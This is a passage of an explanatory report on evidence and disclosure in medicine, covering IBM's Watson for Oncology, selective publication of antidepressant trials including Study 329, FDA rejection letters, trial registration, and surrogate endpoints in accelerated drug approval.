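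STAT's reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers train the software on bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide, with little evidence for any option, what it should recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One of them asked how they could mark a treatment green without evidence. Andrew Seidman, a lead trainer, defended relying on the hospital's experience in such cases and called it "a very unapologetic bias". His argument has some force, since a doctor who rarely sees a particular cancer may well do better with a specialist's opinion.

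The trainers also relied heavily on invented patients, known as synthetic cases. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the trainers had begun with real records, but that IBM found invented cases more suitable because old records reflect outdated treatments. Invented cases are a reasonable way to teach software current practice, but they cannot show whether other treatments work better. Learning that from outcomes would have taken far more data than IBM had. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many, because researchers have to divide them into subgroups that respond differently.

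### MD Anderson's $62 million

MD Anderson wanted its system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, to help community doctors provide the same standard of care as its own specialists. MIT Technology Review reported that the original contract was for $2.4 million. By August 2016 the hospital had paid outside firms more than $62 million, including almost $40 million to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC.

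The University of Texas, which runs MD Anderson, published an internal audit in January 2017. According to the trade magazine CIO, the auditors found that the hospital had extended IBM's contract 12 times. The project began with one blood disorder, then added five types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later. Staff never used the system in clinical care or piloted it outside the hospital. The hospital also switched to a new electronic records system in 2016, and nobody adapted the Advisor to work with it. IBM ended its support that September.

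The auditors mainly criticised how MD Anderson bought the work. DOTmed reported that fees were consistently set just below the amount that needed board approval. The hospital had also spent $11.59 million in donations it had not yet received. The auditors expressly gave no opinion on the science, which the university had asked an outside consultant to review.

Chin called the project a technical success in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She said IBM and PwC had delivered what they owed, though not exactly as the contracts described, because research goals change. The university's chancellor accepted that the goals had shifted but said the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised ones. IBM also called the project a success and said MD Anderson could probably have deployed the system. Yet IBM had agreed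 with the university that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". IBM's statements are consistent only if success meant a working prototype, and IBM had led the public to expect much more.

The collapse is only indirect evidence about Watson for Oncology, because IBM developed that product separately with Memorial Sloan Kettering.

### The internal slides

STAT's first investigation, in September 2017, reported that doctors outside the United States found the software's advice too American. Its second, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), revealed that IBM had known about the unsafe recommendations. It drew on slides that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented in June and July 2017, shortly before he left the company.

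Norden reported that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the software recommended chemotherapy plus the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this case came from system testing and did not involve a real patient. The slides did not mention any harm to patients.

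The slides also contradicted several of IBM's public claims.

| What IBM said publicly | What the slides showed |
|---|---|
| February 2017: the software used "thousands of historical cases" | Doctors had invented the training cases, which numbered from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer |
| June 2017: doctors would "revolt" if IBM took the software away | A doctor at Jupiter said the hospital could not use it for most cases and had bought it partly for marketing |
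| May 2018: Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data" | One or two doctors had trained the software for each type of cancer |

The word "thousands" may have been accurate, since IBM had trained the software on eight cancers by July 2017. The word "historical" was misleading, because a hospital would take it to mean real patients.

IBM replied that it had improved the software through 11 releases in the previous year and had added national treatment guidelines. It also said that STAT's account was out of date, according to HealthExec. Those improvements may have fixed many of the errors, but they do not explain why a senior executive was still overstating the training data ten months after Norden's second presentation. Norden's slides had circulated widely among Watson Health's managers, though some executives who praised the product may not have read them.

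Norden also addressed the lack of a clinical trial in an interview with STAT, comparing Watson to a parachute, which nobody needs a randomised trial to justify. In his slides he had warned colleagues that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst". In Dye's model of disclosure, a firm with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for a firm with no results. IBM could avoid having bad results by not running the study, and would then only have to conceal its reason for not running it.

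### What concordance measures

IBM instead promoted studies of concordance, the share of cases in which the software's advice matches the doctors' choice. Researchers usually count a match if the software marks the doctors' treatment as "recommended" or "for consideration". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies covering 2,463 patients.

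The rates varied widely. The Indian figures below come from Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds*, and the Shanghai figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers the patients in Qingdao, and STAT reported the Danish result.

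| Hospital | Cancer | Cases | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal Hospitals, India | Breast | 638 | 90%, but 73% in a separate retrospective analysis |
| Ruijin Hospital, Shanghai | Colon and rectal | 250 | 91% |
| Qingdao University's hospital, China | Stomach | 235 | 54.5% |
| A hospital in Denmark | Not reported | Unpublished | About 33% |

Watson's recommendations can differ from doctors' choices because of local drug use and insurance coverage, so low agreement does not prove that the software is wrong. In Qingdao, 55 patients received a drug combination called SOX, which is common in China but was not among Watson's options. If IBM had added it, Watson's recommendations would have matched the doctors' choices for 183 of 235 patients (77.9%) instead of 128, with no change in any patient's treatment. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover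 the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. The Danish hospital still had good reason not to buy the software, since its doctors would have rejected most of the advice.

High agreement does not prove the software is right, either, because doctors make mistakes too. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. They paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that patients had received at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both without knowing which was which.

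| | Doctors' treatment acceptable | Doctors' treatment unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Watson's option acceptable | 219 | 19 |
| Watson's option unacceptable | 47 | 28 |

Watson's option was unacceptable in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%), and the doctors' treatment was unacceptable in 47 (15%). In 19 pairs only the doctors' treatment was unacceptable, so following Watson would have improved the treatment. In a different set of 47 pairs only Watson's option was unacceptable, so following it would have made the treatment worse. A simple concordance rate counts both groups against the software.

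The same data also yield different headline figures. The two treatments were identical in 53% of pairs, identical or equally acceptable in 60%, and both acceptable in 70%. All these figures probably overstate the software's performance somewhat, because the researchers included only cases for which Watson's options were available in Thailand and counted identical treatments as acceptable without asking the panel. IBM funded the study and employed some of its authors, but the published results still favoured the doctors.

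Watson can improve a doctor's choice of treatment only when it disagrees with the doctor, is right, and the doctor follows its advice. When it agrees, it might save time or reassure the doctor. At Jupiter, for example, STAT's reporters saw it recommend chemotherapy that the doctors had already identified for a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which Watson changed 5% of decisions in complex breast cancer cases and raised adherence to guidelines from 89% to 97%. This is better evidence than agreement with doctors, but it does not establish that patients lived longer.

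Watson's agreement with specialists matters more at hospitals that have none. At a Mongolian hospital with no cancer doctors, staff followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager at the hospital's majority owner. Those patients had the most to gain from good advice, but no specialist to catch a dangerous recommendation.

Unlike most researchers, Tian and colleagues compared concordance with survival. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the others. But doctors had chosen the treatments without Watson, and the researchers entered the cases into it afterwards. Early-stage cancer was also more common among the matching patients, at 21% compared with 8% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for stage and some other differences, but patients with unusual or difficult disease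 may both receive unusual treatment and die sooner. Testing whether Watson's advice helps patients would require a trial that gives it to some doctors, withholds it from others and compares how their patients fare. Concordance is a proxy for patients' health, like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, and needs separate evidence that the two are linked.

### The sale and the missing fraud case

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Neither company disclosed the price, but news reports put it at more than $1 billion. IBM had spent roughly $4 billion buying health companies, including $2.6 billion on Truven in 2016 for access to 100 million patient records, so it probably recovered only a fraction of that. But the companies it bought mainly supplied data and other software, so the loss reflects its wider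 investment in healthcare more than the failings of Watson for Oncology.

No court or regulator appears to have found that IBM committed fraud over the product. Many of IBM's boldest claims were either too vague to test, such as the "new era of computing", or predictions about what Watson would do. Others were misleading but not wholly false. For example, Memorial Sloan Kettering did train the software, but only a few of its doctors were involved. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, told STAT that IBM's portrayal was "not honest" but fell within the marketing spin that companies increasingly get away with.

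IBM also faced little outside pressure to prove its claims. A South Korean researcher told STAT that neither his country nor the United States required a clinical trial before IBM sold the software. Hospitals that had bought it partly for marketing had little reason to complain in public, and some made even bigger claims. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center told patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation", although the advice came from a few doctors in New York.

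The claim that Watson had ingested all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data is the hardest to defend, because it was about a present fact that IBM could check. Shareholders suing over it would still have had to prove scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness) and show that the origin of one product's training cases mattered to the value of a company as large as IBM. Theranos's investors had put their money into a single technology, so a lie about what it could do directly affected the value of their investment.

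## Selective reporting of drug trials

IBM never ran a rigorous study of Watson that might have embarrassed the company. Drug companies have less choice, because the FDA expects trials showing that a new drug works before approving it. But for decades, companies could largely choose which of their trials doctors read about. The FDA kept a much fuller set of results, which researchers have used to measure what was missing from medical journals.

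### Counting the missing trials

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' tendency to publish positive results more readily than negative ones, as Sparks (2009) recounts in *Prying Open the File Drawer*. In the worst case he described, the journals contain only false positives. If 100 teams test a useless drug, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, about five will find an effect by chance. If only those five publish, a doctor who reads every published study will find five in the drug's favour and none against it.

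The FDA's files can be used to count unpublished drug trials. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application, and must submit a protocol, a written plan for collecting and analysing the data. Afterwards it reports the results using the planned methods and hands over the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis. Because the agency knows about each trial before anyone knows the result, the company cannot quietly drop a failed trial or replace the primary outcome, the measure it chose in advance to decide whether the trial succeeded.

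The FDA has posted many of its reviews of approved drugs online, and researchers have obtained older ones through freedom-of-information requests. *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, a 2004 article by the psychiatrist Erick Turner, pointed out that these reviews often contain more detail than journal articles on the same trials. The reviews are less useful for drugs that the FDA rejected and for trials that companies ran after approval.

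### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants. Turner had worked at the agency as a medical reviewer. The reviews covered 74 short-term trials in which 12,564 adults took either the drug or a placebo. The researchers then looked for a journal article on each trial. When they could not find one, they asked the manufacturer.

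| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Most "questionable" trials had missed their primary outcome but done well on several others.

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those looked positive, or 94%. Leaving out the 23 unpublished trials raises the positive share from 51% to 73%, because the FDA judged 37 of the remaining 51 positive. Presenting 11 more as positive raises it to 94%. If companies had published every trial but still presented those 11 as positive, the share would have been 66%.

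All 11 recast trials had missed their primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a favourable one.

Selective reporting also made the drugs look stronger. Effect size here is the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

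| Trials | Source of the results | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | FDA | 0.15 |
| All | FDA | 0.31 |
| Published | FDA | 0.37 |
| Published | Journals | 0.41 |

The journals inflated the average effect size by 0.10, or 32%. Roughly 0.06 came from trials missing from the journals and 0.04 from how authors reported the published ones. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of eight points, the average advantage over placebo would be about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 in the journals.

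The error can also make later trials too small. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is trying to detect. A team that expected an effect of 0.41 when the true effect was 0.31 would recruit only about 57% of the patients it needed, and might then wrongly conclude that a working drug had failed.

Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials. Selective reporting made modestly effective drugs look better than they were, which matters to a doctor weighing a small benefit against side effects. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished studies or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared only in such articles.

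### Study 329

Paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil, was one of the 12 drugs. Its maker, SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), also tested it on teenagers. In Study 329, which began in 1994, 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks.

The protocol named two primary outcomes. One was the fall in a patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at eight or below. The results below come from *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), which reanalysed the trial according to its protocol.

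| Primary outcome | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 0.27 |

Neither drug did significantly better than placebo. The protocol had set four points as a difference large enough to matter to patients, and paroxetine's advantage was 1.6. The secondary outcomes in the protocol showed no significant benefit either.

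SmithKline Beecham's full report on the trial compared the groups on 28 measures, and the journal article that followed listed eight. Four of the eight were not in the protocol, and those four were the only ones the article reported as significant. If a company tests 28 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 76% chance of getting at least one. Measures of depression are related, so the true chance was probably lower, but a false positive on one related measure also makes false positives on the others more likely.

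According to the company's report, the four measures came from an analysis plan written about two months before the researchers learned which patients had taken which pill. If so, the company could not have picked them for favouring paroxetine. But Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan and never received it. The company's own rules required it to file the change as a protocol amendment, but it had not done so, and the article did not mention that the measures were new.

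The article, whose first author was Martin Keller, appeared in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a study of ghostwriting in medicine, a writer at a communications company produced every draft from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's report, with limited input from the named authors. They thanked her for "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then distributed the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine for uses the FDA had not approved.

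In 2013 a group of researchers asked GSK whether it would correct the record on Study 329 and other trials. GSK did not offer to, but it later gave Le Noury and colleagues access to about 77,000 pages of patient records, which they could read only through a remote desktop. The remote desktop was so slow that they checked the records of just 93 patients.

Their efficacy figures matched those in SmithKline Beecham's report, so the dispute over whether paroxetine worked is about which outcomes should count. The dispute over harm is also about how to classify what happened to patients.

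| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| SmithKline Beecham's full report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

SmithKline Beecham had recorded most of these cases as "emotional lability", a term that few readers would connect with suicide. The article also grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, or 1.8 to one. Headaches and dizziness accounted for 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, the figures are 61 and 15, or about four to one.

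The reanalysis also involved judgement. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers could classify some of the suicidal cases differently, and they ran no statistical tests on the harms. Their declaration of interests lists one of them as an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and another as a paid expert for a law firm in a class action over Study 329. Neither connection affects the efficacy result, which anyone can check against the company's own figures.

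GSK maintained that the article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and was not "false, fraudulent or misleading". *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* recounts that New York's attorney general had alleged otherwise in a 2004 consumer fraud lawsuit. GSK settled that year for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

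In the far larger federal case, GSK agreed in July 2012 to pay $3 billion and plead guilty to misdemeanours, according to BioCentury's *GSK finalizes $3B settlement for federal probes* (2012). One of the three counts was for selling Paxil as a "misbranded" drug, because GSK had promoted it for patients under 18 without FDA approval. The Justice Department alleged that, as part of this promotion, GSK helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about a failed trial, while withholding data from two other trials in which Paxil had also failed. The $3 billion also covered many other drugs and practices, so it does not show how much GSK paid over Study 329. Misbranding is not fraud, and the civil claims remained allegations with no finding of liability, as BioPharm International noted.

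The journal has not retracted the article. On 30 September 2025, after the lawyer George Murgatroyd had sued to force a retraction, it attached an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of possible problems. Peter Doshi, an editor at the BMJ, which published the reanalysis, called the notice "devoid of detail", according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that a judge has since dismissed the suit.

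### Rejection letters and press releases

Investors also depend on what companies choose to tell them about the FDA's decisions. When the agency declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For years the agency kept these letters confidential, so the company's press release was often the only public account.

FDA officials could read both the agency's letters declining to approve drugs and the companies' press releases, and they compared the two in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie et al., 2015). The study covered all 61 applications that first received such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers broke each letter into separate statements and checked whether the company's press release contained a matching one.

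| What the company announced | Letters |
|---|---|
| No press release | 11 |
| A press release that matched nothing in the letter | 13 |
| A press release that matched at least one statement | 37 |

In 24 of the 61 cases (39%), no press release gave any of the FDA's reasons for rejection. Overall, companies' announcements matched only 14% of the statements in the FDA's letters, according to The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason for FDA rejection* (2015).

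Companies' press releases left out some of the FDA's most serious findings, not just routine requests for corrected labels or factory records. In seven letters, the FDA reported that patients who took the drug had died at a higher rate than those who did not. Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) reported that only one company mentioned this in its press release. Lurie told The Rheumatologist that only a minority of press releases made clear that the company could not yet start selling the drug.

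Lurie and colleagues reported that six companies had not disclosed higher death rates, but they published only totals and did not name the companies or drugs. Drug companies had argued that releasing the letters would help their competitors. Details of a manufacturing process may help competitors, but a higher death rate also matters to patients taking similar drugs and to volunteers in other trials. In *Reviving the FDA's Authority to Publicly Explain Why New Drug Applications Are Approved or Rejected*, Herder (2018) saw a "compelling public health rationale" for publishing the letters.

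The FDA began publishing the letters in bulk in July 2025, with more than 200. These concerned drugs it had since approved, so they mostly covered problems that companies had fixed. In September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It still redacts trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. A company that writes a misleading press release now has to expect that investors will soon be able to check it against the letter. This brings drug approvals closer to Grossman and Milgrom's theory, in which people infer bad news from a firm's silence.

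### Registration and the 2007 law

Public trial registers let anyone check published results against a trial's original plan, as the FDA can with its own files. Before enrolling patients, the company or university running a trial posts a description that includes the primary outcome. If it never publishes the results, the entry remains as evidence that the trial took place. If it changes the outcome, readers can find the change by comparing the article with the entry. A public entry for Study 329 would have let readers see in 2001 that the four outcomes the article reported as successes were not among those planned.

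The US government launched its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year, registrations rose by 73% in five months. In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which required the sponsors of many trials to register them and post the results. Results are normally due one year after a trial finishes collecting data on its primary outcome.

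Many sponsors have missed the legal deadline for reporting trial results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results by the deadline for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%.

The government has rarely punished failures to report trial results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) reported in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that by January 2022 it could have collected more than $5 billion in fines but had not done so. They attributed this to an apparent lack of political will. They also noted that many journals that officially require registration in advance still publish trials registered late or not at all. Editors may lose an interesting paper if they enforce the requirement.

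### Whether reporting improved

Turner and colleagues' 2022 study repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. It covered 30 trials and 13,747 patients.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Other trials that companies reported openly | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

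All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, companies reported seven openly and left six unpublished. They combined the remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, in a single article with a favourable result. That article used a different method from the planned one to account for patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the results from the planned method, they found no significant effect.

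A doctor reading the journals would now find 24 of the 30 trials, and 17 of those 24 (71%) would look positive. That is well above the true figure of 50%, but much closer to it than the 94% in the older literature. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But those doses had mostly done well in trials, so companies had less to hide.

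Reporting differed sharply between drugs. Companies openly reported every trial of the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. For vilazodone, they published the two positive trials and none of the five negative ones, so the drug appeared to have succeeded in every trial.

Registration seems to have helped. In Turner and colleagues' list, 22 of the 30 trials have a number in a public register, and companies published all 22, counting the two they combined. They published only two of the eight without a number. Registration may not have caused publication, because companies that register their trials may also be more willing to publish them. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have changed companies' behaviour independently of the law.

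*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, which did not exist when the earlier ones were published.

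Registration could explain the fall if investigators had previously chosen a primary outcome after seeing their results. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. For example, better routine care makes a new drug's benefit harder to detect. Suppose a drug prevents one in five heart attacks, and a trial gives it to 5,000 patients and a placebo to another 5,000. If 10% of patients without the drug have a heart attack, there will be about 500 heart attacks in the placebo group and 400 in the drug group, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. If better care has already cut the risk to 4%, there will be about 200 and 160, which is close to the limit of statistical significance. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first.

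Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. The later trials were no less likely to use a placebo as the comparison, and trials with industry co-funding were no more likely to report a benefit. The antidepressant comparison is still stronger evidence that reporting improved, because the FDA's files show that the share of positive trials hardly changed. To settle the matter for heart research, someone would have to find the original protocols of the 17 early successes and check how many of those trials changed their primary outcome.

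## Surrogate endpoints and accelerated drug approval

Trials that measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, can leave doctors with a false idea of what a drug does for patients, even if the company publishes every trial and reports every outcome it planned to measure. This happens when the surrogate is a poor guide to how patients feel, function or survive.

Companies use surrogate endpoints because they can shorten trials by years. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that among patients treated for one type of early breast cancer, it took about 13 years for 20% to die, but only about six for 20% to relapse or die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths could therefore finish in roughly half the time.

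### When a surrogate is valid

A surrogate such as tumour shrinkage can correlate closely with survival and still be useless for judging a drug. Suppose 30% of patients with a cancer have a mild form. Their tumours shrink on the standard drug, and 20% of them die within five years. The other 70% have an aggressive form. Their tumours don't shrink, and 60% die within five years. A new drug shrinks the mild tumours and some of the aggressive ones, but it doesn't extend anyone's life.

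| | Standard drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumours shrink | 30% | 50% |
| Deaths among those patients | 20% | 36% |
| Deaths among the others | 60% | 60% |
| Deaths overall | 48% | 48% |

Patients whose tumours shrink are less likely to die, whichever drug they take. The new drug shrinks many more tumours but prevents no deaths, because shrinkage was only a sign of mild disease.

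Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a criterion that excludes such cases. The surrogate must "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. If λ is the death rate at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then and Z is the treatment, the criterion is:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

In other words, once a doctor knows how a patient's tumour responded, learning which drug the patient took should not change the estimated risk of death. Tumour shrinkage fails this test in the example, because a patient whose tumour shrank has a 20% risk on one drug and a 36% risk on the other. Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the outcome, which tumour shrinkage does here.

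Prentice's criterion is hard to apply to real data. Researchers next tried to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, but Buyse and colleagues note that this is statistically difficult too. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes another approach, which compares what would happen to the same patient under each treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so this approach needs further assumptions.

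Cancer researchers often compare whole trials instead, checking across many randomised trials whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the final outcome most. They report the result as R², the share of the variation in the treatments' effects on the outcome that is explained by their effects on the surrogate, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Buyse and colleagues give two breast cancer examples. In the first, patients took drugs before surgery, and the surrogate was having no invasive cancer left at the operation. Patients who achieved this had less than half the others' rate of relapse and similar events. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the surrogate barely predicted its effect on those events (R² = 0.03). In the second, the surrogate was time to relapse or death, and the outcome was survival. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients,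 a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on survival much better (R² = 0.85).

Buyse and colleagues give two reasons, besides hidden differences between patients, why a surrogate can fail across trials. The treatment may affect survival by another route, such as a lethal side effect. Doctors may also act on the surrogate, for instance by giving stronger drugs to patients who still have cancer at surgery, which can even out survival between the groups.

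A surrogate can also become less reliable as medicine changes. In advanced bowel cancer, survival could once be predicted almost perfectly from the time until the cancer worsened or the patient died, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. By then, patients had more treatments available after their cancer worsened, so the first drug had less influence on when they died.

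### Irregular heartbeats and HIV

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature beats in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether this saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether it did.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes patients with at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Researchers first tried to suppress the beats with one of three drugs, which worked in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). They then randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already done well on the surrogate. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, the results after an average of ten months were:

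| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, until deaths rose in that group too.

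CAST showed that the surrogate endpoint was unreliable for these drugs in these patients. It did not show that the drugs harm everyone with a heart problem, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied CAST's results too widely.

HIV researchers also wanted a faster measure than deaths. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* explains that serious illness from HIV develops over many years, so a trial that waits for it has to be long and large. Researchers can instead measure viral load, the amount of virus in each patient's blood. They commonly count the patients with fewer than 50 copies per millilitre after 48 weeks. Viral load is now an accepted endpoint for HIV drugs worldwide.

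Shoko and Chikobvu (2019), in *A superiority of viral load over CD4 cell count when predicting mortality*, found that viral load predicted deaths among treated patients better than a count of the immune cells that HIV destroys. On its own, this is the kind of evidence that misled heart doctors, because premature beats also predicted deaths. The stronger argument for viral load is that HIV causes the disease by multiplying and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so viral load is directly on the causal path from treatment to outcome. Premature beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs used to suppress them had other effects on the heart. Even a good surrogate for benefit can miss harm, so HIV trials also have to record side effects.

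### Approval before the answer

A company can win regular FDA approval for a drug using a validated surrogate such as viral load. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which allows unvalidated surrogates. The drug must treat a serious condition and meet an unmet need, and the surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA grants regular approval if the trial verifies a benefit and can withdraw the drug's approval if it doesn't.

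HIV drugs were the original reason for the programme, but between 2010 and 2020 more than 80% of accelerated approvals went to cancer drugs. The surrogate endpoints for cancer drugs are usually tumour shrinkage or the time until the cancer worsens, which are only weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life, according to Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. The first trials often have few patients and no control group.

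Confirmatory trials have been the weak point of accelerated approval. Companies have often finished them late, and the FDA has sometimes been slow to act when one failed. Companies have little financial reason to hurry. Naci and colleagues cite research finding that the price of a cancer drug with accelerated approval does not rise when a trial shows that the drug extends life, whereas a failed trial can end sales.

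In 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA set timing requirements for confirmatory trials. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the act also lets the agency withdraw an accelerated approval more quickly. Hayes (2024), in *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty*, reported that the FDA used its new powers in February 2024 to withdraw Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Starting the confirmatory trial early should also help, since *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials already running at the time of approval finished sooner.

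### How many cancer drugs proved their benefit

In a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff of Harvard Medical School counted 46 cancer drug uses that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, which left at least five years to show whether each use benefited patients. (One drug can have several uses, each approved separately.) Naci and colleagues later counted 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020 and followed them to November 2024. The 2024 figures below come from Hayes and from the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

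| | Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uses counted | 46 | 90 |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) | 51 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) | 16 (18%) |
| Confirmatory trial unfinished | 7 (15%) | 23 (26%) |
| Shown to extend life | 14 (30%) | 27 (30%) |
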